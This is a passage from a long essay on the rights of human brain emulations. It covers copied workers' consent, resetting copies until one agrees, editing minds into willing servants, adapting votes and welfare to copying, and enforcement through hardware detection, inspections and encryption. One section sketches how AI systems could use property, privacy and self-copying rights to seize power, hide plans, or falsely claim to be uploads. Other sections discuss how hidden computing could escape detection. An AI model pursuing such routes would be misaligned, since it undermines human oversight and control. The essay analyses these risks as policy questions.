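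This is a drawback of letting copies leave, and some people in Ruth's position would be worse off. The company could reduce it by lending the money and recovering it from the copies' wages. Each of the hundred copies should owe only $2,000 of the $200,000, because if each owed the whole sum, the company would collect $20 million. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, and that copy families could insure against this. But if the copies who stayed had to pay for the one who left, they would have a reason to stop her from leaving.

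A copy would also risk much more than a soldier does. A soldier can check the date and know when his service ends. A host that reset a copy every Friday could keep her in her first week of work for decades, while she believed she had nearly ten years to go. Block's father knows roughly what he is selling, but Ruth could not know how long any of her copies would really work.

### If the copy is somebody new

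If the copy is a new person, she has not agreed to anything. She remembers signing the agreement, but someone else signed it. Even parents, who make many decisions for their children, cannot sell ten years of a grown daughter's work.

The company might claim that it was keeping faith with Ruth against a later self who had lost her sense of duty. *Parfit and the Russians* discusses a similar example from Parfit. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that the older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. But the Russian is giving away land he expects to inherit, and his wife isn't keeping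 it, whereas Ruth's company would be holding a person and profiting from her work.

The company could also point out that the copy would never have existed without the contract. *Designing People to Serve* (2012), by the philosopher Steve Petersen, illustrates this point with Rumpelstiltskin. The miller's daughter promises him her first child in return for help marrying the king. Without the promise, she would have had a different first child or none, so the child who goes to Rumpelstiltskin cannot complain that he would otherwise have had a better life. Petersen finds this conclusion counterintuitive, and mentions the view that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than the alternatives, even if it harms nobody in particular.

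However the puzzle is solved, it is about whether to create someone. When the copy asks to leave in her third year, she already exists, and holding her against her will makes her worse off than letting her go. A slave owner who brought a child's parents together did not gain a right to keep her, even if she would not have existed without his decision.

The copy should therefore be free to leave whether or not she is Ruth. If she is, she may owe the company money. If she isn't, the company can seek repayment from Ruth's estate.

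### Asking until someone agrees

A more careful company would ask each copy, after she woke, whether she wanted the job. If the company accepted a refusal, this would be much better than relying on an old signature. But the company could also reset each copy who refused and ask again.

Suppose Ruth would refuse the job 99 times in 100. The chance that at least one of *n* freshly restored copies accepts is:

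1 − 0.99^*n*

With 69 copies, the chance is about 50%. With 300, it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If each conversation took five minutes, the company could ask all 300 in 25 hours on one machine running at human speed.

The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but copies restored from the same state might not give independent answers. If the emulation had no random element and a recording made the offer in the same words, all 300 would give the same answer. Or the 1% might be the chance, given what the company knew about Ruth, that she would always accept. Asking 300 times would then be no more likely to succeed than asking once. To get different answers, the company would have to vary its wording or the copy's surroundings. It could also learn from each refusal which arguments nearly worked, which might make later attempts more successful than the formula predicts.

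The copy who finally accepted might mean it. But a person's consent is normally evidence that she wants the bargain, and this method would get a "yes" from almost anyone who didn't want it. On average, the company would hear 99 refusals before the first acceptance. A drug company that ran 300 trials and published only the one that succeeded would have similarly poor evidence for its drug.

The refusals also count against the company on either view of identity. If the copies are all Ruth, she has refused many times and the company has made her forget it. If they are different people, the last one has at least agreed for herself, but the company has ended the others' lives for refusing. If the last one knew that, she agreed under threat of death. If she didn't, the company hid something that anyone would want to know before accepting.

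Hanson mentions a harsher version in his 1994 essay, in which someone changes uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and reruns the experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't advocate this, but expects somebody would do it if it worked. He also suspects it would be unnecessary, because ordinary human values vary enough to supply willing workers.

A right to leave would make it less profitable to keep asking copies until one accepts. The copy who accepted would have almost the same character as the ones who refused, so she might well change her mind the next day.

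### Minds that want to serve

A host would not need to keep asking if it could run people who were glad to serve, whether it had selected them for this or edited them. Petersen has defended the creation of willing servants since *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). In his later chapter he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make any kind of person at the push of a button, and considers a series of increasingly controversial buttons:

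1. The first makes someone much like us.
2. The next makes someone with an unusual love of mathematics or sculpture.
3. Another makes someone who enjoys helping other people more than anything else.
4. The last makes someone whose greatest joy is clean, folded laundry.

Petersen argues that evolution could produce people with a love of art or of helping others, and that it would not be wrong to give birth to one. He concludes that it would not be wrong to make an identical person on purpose, and he applies the same reasoning to the laundry lover. In his view, her owners would not be using her merely as a tool, because she would be pursuing her own goals. He also thinks an inborn desire to do laundry would make her no less free than an inborn desire for food makes everyone else.

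But Petersen distinguishes his cases from brainwashing someone who already has contrary desires, and editing an upload would usually be closer to brainwashing. A copy of Ruth would wake up wanting to see her daughter, and a host that wanted a contented servant would have to remove that wish. Petersen also says it would be wrong to force a servant to keep working if she reasoned her way out of wanting to, so his defence of willing servants doesn't justify taking away their right to leave. He admits that his conclusion still sometimes feels "ethically fishy" to him.

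Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights*, think nobody should design a person to place too little value on her own life. Their example is a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel, which introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and looks forward to killing itself for them. They suppose that the cow's mind is equal to the diners', so its life is worth as much as theirs, but it values that life less than their dinner. They have no objection to people who risk their lives for a great cause, but they blame the cow's makers for giving it so little self-respect.

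Their second objection concerns how the servant got her values. They imagine two conscious space probes that dive into the Sun to collect data. The first wakes up already wanting to make the dive and sets off at once. The second grows up with robot parents, goes to school, learns about other ways to live and eventually chooses the same mission. Both die happy, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe's choice is more fully its own. They conclude that any being able to reflect on its values should have the time and experience to change them.

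This objection is stronger against editing uploads than against selecting them. A humble, hard-working adult whom a host chose to copy would remember a childhood, other jobs and years of deciding what she cared about, much like the second probe. An edited copy would be more like the first probe. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A similar argument would apply to a host that edited an upload into a servant.

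The objection about self-respect could also apply to a selected upload, if the host picked her because she asked for so little. But we let humble people work as butlers, and it would be insulting to tell one that his agreement didn't count. The objection is a reason for the host not to copy such a person a million times, but it doesn't justify overruling a copy who already exists and likes her work.

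If the servants really were willing, the host would lose very little by letting them leave, because few would go. Some might change their minds after years of work or after meeting uploads who lived differently, and the right to leave would protect them. It would not protect a copy whom the host had edited so that she could never want to leave, and protecting her would require a limit on the editing.

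### Copies that last an afternoon

Other copies would not live long enough to reconsider. For example, a host could start a copy of Ruth after lunch, give her a tax return to check, delete her at six and start a fresh copy in the morning.

On one view, deleting a copy resembles forgetting. Some patients talk to their doctors under light sedation and remember none of it the next day, but nobody thinks a person has died. Shulman points out that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might feel the same about deletion if a copy from the night before replaced the deleted one.

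The other view is that the afternoon copy dies when she is deleted. The sedated patient goes home afterwards, but nothing the copy does or feels continues past six o'clock. The copy is in much the same position as the man on Earth in the Branch-Line Case. Parfit argues that this man's prospect is not nearly as bad as ordinary death, because being destroyed and replicated is about as good as surviving. But even Parfit writes that the thought of his replica would console him only a little.

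Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive Parfit's first machine, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. He notes that the question was about someone whose replica comes afterwards, not about two copies, one of which ends while the other continues. The survey is therefore weak evidence that deleting the afternoon copy would be harmless.

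The two views differ less if deleting a copy matters less the more recently she split from the others. After five years apart, a copy of Ruth might have close friends and opinions that no other copy shared, so it would be much less plausible to call her deletion forgetting.

Members of Shulman's loyal groups might accept deletion because they thought they would survive in the other copies, or because they cared more about a shared goal than their own survival. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could continue her projects and commitments.

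She could also try to pass this willingness on to her copies. Shulman argues that an upload who is about to become two copies, and who cares equally about both, would want them to care equally about each other and would use training to make them do so. Her motive might be kind, but she would be shaping two later people so that either would give up her life for the other. Their agreement should then be treated with as much suspicion as the agreement of a servant whose host had trained her to obey.

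Shulman also suggests that members could consent in advance to the early deletion that keeps them loyal. That consent would be a poor guide to what a copy wants later, because the time limit is meant to end her before she comes to disagree. The host should therefore ask the afternoon copy again at six. If she thinks of deletion as forgetting an afternoon, she will agree, and asking will have taken only a minute. If she refuses, the host could pause her and store her file, which would take no more computing time than deleting her.

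## Which rights would have to change for people who can be copied

If a legislature recognised uploads as persons, it could give them most human rights unchanged. Even if one woman had a million copies, others would only have to leave the copies alone to respect their right not to be tortured. But if each copy also had a vote and a public income, she could win an election or empty the treasury by making enough copies.

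Philosophers call a right not to be interfered with a negative right, and a right to be given something a positive right. Most negative rights survive copying, because respecting them for one more person places very little burden on everyone else. Bans on torture and forced labour could apply to uploads without changes. The right to go to court could too, although courts cost public money. A judge could hear a thousand copies with the same complaint in one case, as judges already do for buyers of a faulty product.

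Some rights are hard to uphold when people can be copied quickly. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes equal votes, an adequate standard of living and the right to found a family. No government could honour all three for people who could double their number every day. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively list ways to adapt such rights. A reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and likens it to an update of the declaration for new circumstances. This criticism is weaker for uploads than for other digital minds, because uploads would think like humans.

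In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest testing any special rule for uploads by asking whether we would accept it for biological humans in the same position. They imagine people who could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how fast such people could reproduce, so a similar limit on uploads need not be discrimination.

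### Votes

If an upload and all her copies each made one copy of themselves every day, there would be 2^*n* of her after *n* days. That is 1,048,576 after 20 days and 268 million after 28, far more than the number of people who vote in an American presidential election.

Nobody could run a million uploads at once with present hardware, since at 20,000 chips each they would need 20 billion chips. But a copy wouldn't have to run for long to vote. If a host needed five minutes to start a copy, let it vote online and pause it, one machine could produce 8,640 votes in a month of early voting. At $40,000 an hour, each vote would cost about $3,300, which a rich candidate in a close local election might pay.

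Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A million copies of Ruth, the tax accountant, would then share one vote, and a candidate preferred by 600,000 of them would get six-tenths of it.

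If all copies of a person shared one vote, nobody could gain influence by copying themselves, but the rule would become less fair as the copies grew apart. After thirty years, one of a million copies would still have a millionth of a vote, even if she had her own career and friends and a thief had made the copies. If copies of a few dozen people filled nearly every job, as Hanson thinks possible, almost the whole workforce would share a few dozen votes.

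A waiting period before copies could vote would treat them more like children, who wait 18 years. Someone who made a million copies would have to keep them running all that time, and by the end they might disagree with her. This would cost $18 billion at $1,000 a year for each copy, but only $18 million if the price fell to $1 a year. The law would also have to say whether the wait was measured in calendar time or in time the copy experienced. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in under a week, and would experience 18,000 years if it had to wait 18 calendar years.

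Limiting the number of copies would let each one keep a full vote, but it would restrict people's freedom the most. The law would also still have to deal with illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. That would penalise the copies for what their maker did, so delaying their right to vote would be fairer than denying it for life.

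These remedies would work better together. New copies could share one vote until they had lived apart for 18 calendar years, then get one each. A yearly limit on copying would keep any family of copies from dominating the electorate once its members could vote separately. Humans who could duplicate themselves would probably want much the same rules.

### A guaranteed income

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, without conditions. Suppose a country of a million people spends $10 billion a year on one, and a single upload living there starts to double daily. Each person's payment is the budget divided by the number of humans and uploads:

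| Day | Copies | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $9,990 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $4,881 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $9.30 |

Officials might not notice anything wrong on day 10, and by day 30 the scheme would be worthless.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be much cheaper to keep than humans. An equal payment to humans and uploads would then fall below what a human needs while still being enough for an upload. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, because the money that kept one human alive for a day might run an upload for a year. At present estimates, however, uploads would cost far more to keep than humans, since $10,000 would run one for 15 minutes. Even then, a host could cheat by registering thousands of paused copies and collecting their payments, so the government would have to pay only for running copies.

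One of Shulman and Bostrom's remedies is to require anyone who wants to make a copy to first post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. If a copy cost $1,000 a year to run and safe investments paid 4%, the bond would be $25,000. The copy would need nothing from the public, but poor uploads could not afford to have descendants. The government could instead issue a fixed number of copying permits each year and share them out equally. This would be fairer to the poor, but the permits would not cover the cost of the copy's computing time.

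A government could also reserve the income for biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that very alien minds might be owed different treatment. They don't extend this to minds as close to ours as whole brain emulations. An upload who had worked in a town for years would also have closer ties to its people than most foreigners do.

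Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a much richer world. Digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources would receive 99.99% of everything, and humans would receive 0.01%. They think humans might find this at least 90% as good as keeping it all, because digital minds would create so much wealth. But the economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before 0.01% of it matched humanity's present income. Even at the 45% yearly growth in Hanson's model, that would take about 25 years, and humans would need a much larger share in the meantime.

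### What a copy would own and owe

Suppose a free upload of Ruth has saved $300,000 and makes two copies. Sandberg asked in Live Science whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups would get a share too.

An equal split would leave each of the three with $100,000, which would discourage careless copying. But if a thief ran two stolen copies, Ruth would lose two-thirds of her savings. If new copies got nothing, they would wake up remembering money they no longer had and might need a loan the same day. A better rule would require a written agreement before any copying, with the bond as a minimum. Ruth would have good reason to make the terms fair, because all three would remember signing and any of them might be the one who got less. A thief who made copies should have to pay the copies' share himself.

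If Ruth copied herself, her debts would have to go with her savings. Otherwise she could leave all her debts with one copy, who would go bankrupt, and all her property with another.

A backup should own nothing while a more recent version is running, since its share of the property would sit unused. But if the running upload is destroyed, the backup should inherit her property when someone restarts it. If her relatives inherited the property instead, they would profit from never restarting the backup.

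Sandberg also asks whether contracts and marriages would bind every copy. If a tenant renting a server became three people, the landlord should not have to house them all, nor should a husband have to stay married to all three if his wife were copied. The copies could choose one of themselves to take over each contract, and adding any others would require the other party's agreement. A marriage is harder to assign, because the husband would want a say in which of them stayed and the other two might still love him.

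The copies would also share valuable skills, and Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict one copy's freedom to sell this shared intellectual property, or nobody would invest in training. If one copy of Ruth sold her file for $50,000, the buyer could run it as cheap accountants who undercut the other two. The file would also contain the others' memories up to the time they separated. The law could therefore require a copy to get the others' agreement before selling her file, while leaving her free to take any job.

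### Who would answer for a crime

Suppose Ruth embezzles $1 million and then makes nine copies. If the law held only one of the ten guilty, a criminal could make a copy, delete herself and let the copy go free. If all ten were guilty and the sentence was five years, a single theft would lead to a combined 50 years in prison.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already punishes people for what they did in the past, and suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility in a similar way. Debts are simple to share, because ten copies who owed $1 million could repay it once between them. Prison is harder. A five-year sentence could be split into six months for each copy, but then any criminal could shorten her own sentence by making more copies. A court could instead sentence each copy according to the danger she still posed, and treat copying after a crime as an attempt to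 escape.

Only the copy who commits a crime after the split, and anyone who helps, should be held responsible for it. If Ruth planned a robbery and then made a copy to carry it out, both would remember the planning and could be guilty of conspiracy. Sandberg notes that copies would be obvious witnesses against each other because of what they know. But a copy who testified about events before the split would be describing what she remembered doing herself, so she might claim the right not to incriminate herself.

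Punishing individuals would not deter a group whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for it. One copy could rob a bank, send the money to the others and accept her sentence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. A court could take back the money and close the business it was meant to fund. The court should not fine copies who knew nothing about the robbery and gained nothing from it.

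The length of a prison sentence would also depend on how fast the prisoner's mind ran. At a thousand times human speed, the robber would live through ten years in less than four days, and her victims might meet her again the same week. Pausing her for ten calendar years would protect the public at little cost, but she would experience none of that time. Sentencing laws would have to specify both how long the public needed protection and how much time the prisoner should live through.

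### Rights that only uploads would need

The journalist George Dvorsky repeats in Gizmodo a list of seven rights that he proposed for human and humanlike emulations in 2010. They include rights not to be shut down, experimented on or edited against one's will. The others are access to one's own source code, freedom to copy or not copy oneself, privacy of mental states, and self-determination. Hanson answered with a post called *Random Rights Are Bad*. Somebody would have to respect each new right and bear its cost:

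| Right | Who would have the duty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No copying without consent | Anyone holding the file | Security; lost income from copies |
| No editing without consent | Host; anyone repairing the upload | Slower repairs and research |
| Privacy of the stored mind | Host, employers and police | Encryption; harder investigations |
| Control of one's hardware | Host, as seller or landlord | Buying or leasing computers |
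| A usable running speed | Whoever made the upload, then the state | Computing time |
| Storage instead of deletion | Host, then a public archive | Disk space and security |
| A way to leave a host | The old host | Data transfer; lost profit |

Dvorsky treats copying oneself and refusing to be copied as a single right. But an upload who refuses deprives others only of the profit they would have made from her copies, while one who makes copies may strain elections and public budgets. A legislature could therefore protect refusal absolutely and still limit copying. Dvorsky adds that the law would have to stop uploads from enslaving their own copies.

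Consent would not make every edit acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it is an unreliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant person copies herself into a large exploited underclass. They suggest banning some kinds of mental modification and, for others, letting an earlier saved state approve or veto the change after seeing its effects. For example, technicians might save an upload, treat her insomnia, let the treated version live for a month, and then ask the saved version whether to keep the change. If the saved version said no, there would be two people, one asking to undo the other. So the method suits small edits that the treated version would not mind reversing. An edit that removed the wish to leave would be safer to ban.

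In a 2014 paper quoted by Chomanski, Sandberg proposes strict privacy for uploads and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant machines might help. Few uploads could afford to own 20,000 chips. It would cost less to lease them securely, with the host required to give long notice before ending the lease and creditors barred from seizing the machine. Lenders would charge more, because they could no longer threaten to take the hardware a debtor runs on.

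An upload would also need some control over the virtual world she lived in. Its designers could make violence impossible by never transmitting the signals of a punch or a gunshot, and could free everyone from hunger and disease. But a dictator with the same control could reset the whole community to an earlier state whenever it was about to remove him. He could rule for as long as the server lasted, because he would not have to age or die. Residents should have a say in any change to their world's basic rules, and the host should not be able to reset them without their consent.

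Sandberg has also raised the idea of "time-rate rights", such as a right to run at human speed to take part in ordinary society. This would be the most expensive right in the table, at about $350 million a year for each upload at present estimates. Human speed might not be enough if most other uploads ran a thousand times faster. A right not to be sped up without consent would be much cheaper, and would prevent an upload from accidentally being left to experience years of solitary confinement over a weekend.

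Storing an upload would be far cheaper than running one. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% as much on this as on running them. For an upload who cost $40,000 an hour to run, that would be $320 for an eight-hour shift. The host could save space by recording only how each copy differed from the file it started from.

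BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand to be run from time to time. Without such a right, an upload could be stored and never run again. The law could require hosts to run each stored upload for one day every ten years, when she could look for work or a new host. Uploads should also be able to refuse storage, because some would rather be deleted than leave a file that a thief might steal.

For an upload to leave a host without creating an unwanted copy, the old host would have to pause her, send her file to the new host and wait for confirmation that it had arrived intact. The old host would then delete its own version, including any backups, before the new one started her. Bostrom and Shulman think such a transfer can serve a person's interest in surviving and need not be objectionable if she consents. She would also need somewhere to go, and Chomanski suggests letting uploads choose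 their citizenship, so that countries would have to compete for their taxes by treating them well.

### Which rights to grant first

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would leave governments little time to learn by trial and error. They therefore want people to start designing institutions now for new areas of governance, including the rights of digital beings.

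Negative rights would be a practical place to start, particularly the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Companies already have all three, so courts would know how to apply them. Legislators could grant them without agreeing on what consciousness is or finding money for anyone's computing time. An upload who could sue for unpaid wages and spend them on a better host would be much harder to exploit. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) makes a related case, arguing that AI systems able to own things and trade with humans would have more to gain from peace than from conflict.

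But MacAskill and Moorhouse also list AI takeover among the challenges to prepare for, and some rights could make a takeover easier. An AI system that could own property and make contracts could buy computers, hire people and pay for political campaigns. Strong privacy rights could let it hide its plans, and a right to copy itself could let it multiply its workforce. An ambitious family of fast uploads could use these rights in the same way. An AI system might also claim to be an upload to get these rights.

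This danger is a reason to grant some rights before others. Nobody could use a right not to be tortured, edited or forced to work to seize power, so uploads should have those rights, and the right to enforce them in court, from the first day. Property and contract rights could follow almost immediately, with limits on how much computing power one family could control. The right to vote could wait until limits on copying were working. Uploads should also have a right to storage from the first day, even though it is a positive right, because without it a host could lawfully delete an upload who had property rights but no money to pay for hosting.

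## How protections could be enforced

Laws protecting uploads would be unusually hard to enforce because often nobody would know there was a victim. A murder inquiry usually starts with a body or a missing person. If a host secretly copied an upload named Ruth, made the copy work for a year and then deleted her, there would be no body, and nobody would report Ruth missing because the original Ruth would still be at her desk. The copy could have run on any computer with enough memory and speed. She could have called for help only through that computer, and the host could have blocked her messages or answered them while pretending to be the police.

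### Finding a hidden copy

Hanson writes in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that hidden slavery might be very hard to detect unless somebody continually inspected every object that could house a computer. He is arguing against minimum wages, but the same difficulty would affect any law protecting uploads.

Whether he is right depends on how much hardware an upload would need. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates for a human brain that range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15, though it has far too little memory to hold a brain. The highest estimate would require ten billion clusters like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they described it. They expect a moderately detailed model of a human brain to need a cluster roughly in Colossus's class.

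On today's chips, an upload would be hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so an upload running on 20,000 would draw about 26 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. A 2023 estimate counted only about 500 sites of that size worldwide, which is a manageable number for inspectors to check. A determined government might still hide one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether data centres could be hidden on the sea floor, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites could be detected.

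But even on optimistic assumptions, the first human upload would not run until the late 2040s. Chips' performance per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Memory bandwidth, which may matter more for a brain model, has grown 1.6-fold every two years. The table extends both trends to 2048, but they may not hold that long.

| Hardware for one upload | Power | American homes using the same power |
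|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s today | 26 MW | About 22,000 |
| Equivalent in 2048, at the pace of memory bandwidth | About 150 kW | About 120 |
| Equivalent in 2048, at the pace of performance per watt | About 0.8 kW | Less than one |

A satellite would not detect either of the 2048 machines. So Hanson's claim looks false for today's hardware but close to true for the hardware uploads would probably run on.

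A host would find it hard to spread one upload across many small sites. Brain models typically update every neuron and synapse each tenth of a millisecond, while a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If two sites that far apart had to exchange signals at every update, the upload could run at no more than a fiftieth of human speed. That would make it useless as a worker but might not deter a kidnapper.

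Tracing AI chips to their owners might work better than looking for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a government with search powers could find more. But if the owners of even a million chips were unknown, those chips could run 50 uploads at 20,000 chips each, or 50,000 uploads if better methods cut the requirement to 20 chips each.

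Instead of using a secret building, a host could rent chips in an ordinary data centre and tell its owner he was running a weather model. At present prices, a customer who spent $40,000 an hour would attract attention, but one who rented 20 chips would not.

### Licences, inspections and penalties

Public bodies could protect uploads by deciding who may create them, inspecting the hosts and punishing abuse. Chomanski examines this idea through his story of a genie who offers Balthasar a child he could alter or kill at will. He asks whether Balthasar may accept and whether the genie may make the offer. The second question is about what rules a society should have. The genie would not need to vet Balthasar or check on him later if everyone were perfectly just, and vetting would be useless if everyone were thoroughly cruel.

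Chomanski thinks creators of uploads would need to be licensed, monitored and threatened with punishment, because real people are mostly self-interested and often ignorant. But he worries that the officials in charge would be just as self-interested and ignorant, and that companies wanting licences would lobby them. He cites a philosopher who makes the same objection to licensing parents, arguing that politics often shapes rules about parenting more than evidence does.

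He compares monitoring the treatment of uploads to child protection. Several studies found that neither compulsory reporting of suspected abuse nor investigations by child protective services affected children's wellbeing. Anecdotal reports also describe officials abusing their power. He expects uploads to fare worse, because parents usually love their children and few hosts would feel the same about an upload. He has similar doubts about the boards that review research on humans.

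This evidence is weaker than Chomanski suggests. Officials investigate families that are already in trouble, so it is hard to know how those children would have done without an investigation. Studies of investigated families also miss any parents who behaved better because they feared an investigation. And he compares real public bodies with private ones that do not exist yet and so have no failures to count.

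Embryo research is a closer comparison. Since 1991, a British authority has licensed and inspected every laboratory that creates human embryos or experiments on them, and unlicensed work is a crime. The authority deals with a limited number of known laboratories and expert staff, as a regulator of uploading probably would in the first years.

A host could reset an abused upload before an inspector arrived, so inspectors would need more evidence than a visit could provide. The law could require the host's computers to report every start, pause, edit, reset and deletion to the regulator as it happened. Inspectors could then compare these reports with the host's electricity bill. If a host reported running one upload on 20,000 chips but used enough power for 40,000, it would have to account for the difference.

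Some methods researchers have proposed for monitoring AI would be unsuitable for uploads. One is to rerun part of a declared computation and check that the result matches. With an upload, this would create another copy who had to live through the same hours. Another is to cut the power to a suspicious site. Unless inspectors first saved every running upload, this would erase whatever the uploads had experienced since their last backup.

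Penalties would have to be severe if detection was rare. To deter someone who cares only about money, a fine must satisfy:

chance of being caught × fine > gain from the crime

If a thief could make $600,000 by questioning a stolen copy, and the police caught one such thief in 50, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to deter theft. Few thieves could pay that, so the law would need prison sentences too. It could also raise the chance of catching them by paying informers. Under the American False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A similar share of a large fine would give a technician who knew about a hidden copy a good reason to report it.

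One reply to the worry about selfish officials draws on republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who think official power is acceptable if citizens can effectively contest how officials use it. An inspector who ignored abuse would then have to answer to courts, elected representatives and the public. Chomanski doubts that voters would make the effort, since most know little about even basic policy and might not care about uploads.

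He may be too pessimistic about whether they would care. In 2018 about 63% of California voters supported a ban on selling meat and eggs from tightly confined animals, even though the animals could not vote or return the favour. But most of those voters have probably never checked whether anyone enforces the ban. For uploads, charities and journalists would have to check enforcement, and they could do so only if the regulator published its findings. Uploads who were already free could contest decisions themselves, and would know better than anyone what to look for.

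### Protection agencies and chosen citizenship

Chomanski prefers a system that doesn't depend on a single authority. Uploads who earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and could switch to a competitor if one did a bad job. The agencies would also have a reason to look for mistreated uploads, because each one would be a potential customer. He suggests they might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. His proposal to let uploads choose their citizenship would make countries compete for them in the same way.

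This might work for an upload who was already fairly free. She would need three things before she could hire anyone:

- **An income.** A slave has none, and a free upload on subsistence pay would have little to spend on security.
- **Legal capacity.** In a country where uploads were not legal persons, she could not make a binding contract or sue an agency that took her money and did nothing.
- **A channel to the outside.** She would have to learn that the agencies existed and get a message to one.

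A host could block all three. An agency that suspected abuse would also need a court order to enter the host's building, so it would still depend on judges and police. If the agency served whoever paid most, the host could usually outbid the upload. Competition would therefore add to public enforcement but could not replace it.

People could arrange some protection for their uploads before being scanned. Chomanski notes that they could hire an agency to do this if uploading preserved personal identity. They could also hire one if the upload would be somebody new, just as parents can hire a guardian for a child. The agency could hold its fee in a fund, speak to the upload every week and sue if the host refused to allow this. But it would not know about a stolen copy.

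In another of Chomanski's stories, a genie can save stray kittens and puppies, who would otherwise die before they could feel anything, by giving them to families as pets. Whether this is right again depends on how people would treat them. Since emulated animals can't hire anyone, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. This may be more useful than the agencies. He admits that the outsiders would profit from abuse, but suggests that companies insuring the creators against lawsuits might have a reason to prevent it.

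The same rule would help human uploads who could not reach a court, because a charity, a former employee or another copy of the same person could sue for them. Another copy might be the best choice, because she would know how the victim thought and have a strong personal reason to find her.

### Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware

Sandberg suggests two technical safeguards, encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Chomanski objects that the same imperfect people would have to introduce them. That is true, but once in place, good encryption would protect an upload from its host, whatever the host's motives.

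Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. The owner encrypts the data and sends it to a server, which computes on it in encrypted form and returns an answer that only someone with the key can read. A stranger could run an upload encrypted this way on his own machine without being able to search her memories. A thief could copy the file, but he couldn't read the copy's work without the key.

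The method is still far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a small language model, Llama-3-8B, under this encryption. Processing a prompt of 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 would need around a hundredth of a second, so encryption made it roughly 10,000 times slower. If an upload were slowed by the same factor, an hour of her time would cost about $400 million instead of $40,000.

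More chips would not fully solve this. The encryption used in You et al. allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the computer must refresh the data. Each refresh took 11.5 milliseconds on eight H100s. A brain model that updated every tenth of a millisecond would need 10,000 steps for each second of experience. If each step needed one refresh, that second would take nearly two minutes to compute, even with enough chips to handle every neuron at once. But the field is improving quickly: on the same type of chip, their system ran another language model about 24 times faster than an earlier system.

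Encryption alone would not stop a host from resetting an upload. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, proposes a way to prevent this. The upload would live in a virtual home whose program nobody outside could read or alter, and a small, trusted chip would guard its timeline:

1. The chip numbers every message that arrives for the upload and signs it with a secret key.
2. After each signature, the chip's counter goes up by one and can never go back.
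3. The home ignores any message that does not carry the next number it expects.

Suppose the host restores yesterday's version of the upload, which is waiting for message 500. The chip has already reached message 900 and will never sign a new message 500, so the host cannot ask that version anything new. He could replay the old messages, but the upload would only relive the same day and give the same answers.

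Hiding the whole program would take much more computation than ordinary homomorphic encryption, and the program might run ten billion times slower than it would openly. Christiano hopes to hide only a small controller this way and use faster encryption for the rest of the mind. He thinks the slowdown will eventually shrink enough to make this practical for some digital people, but probably not for most.

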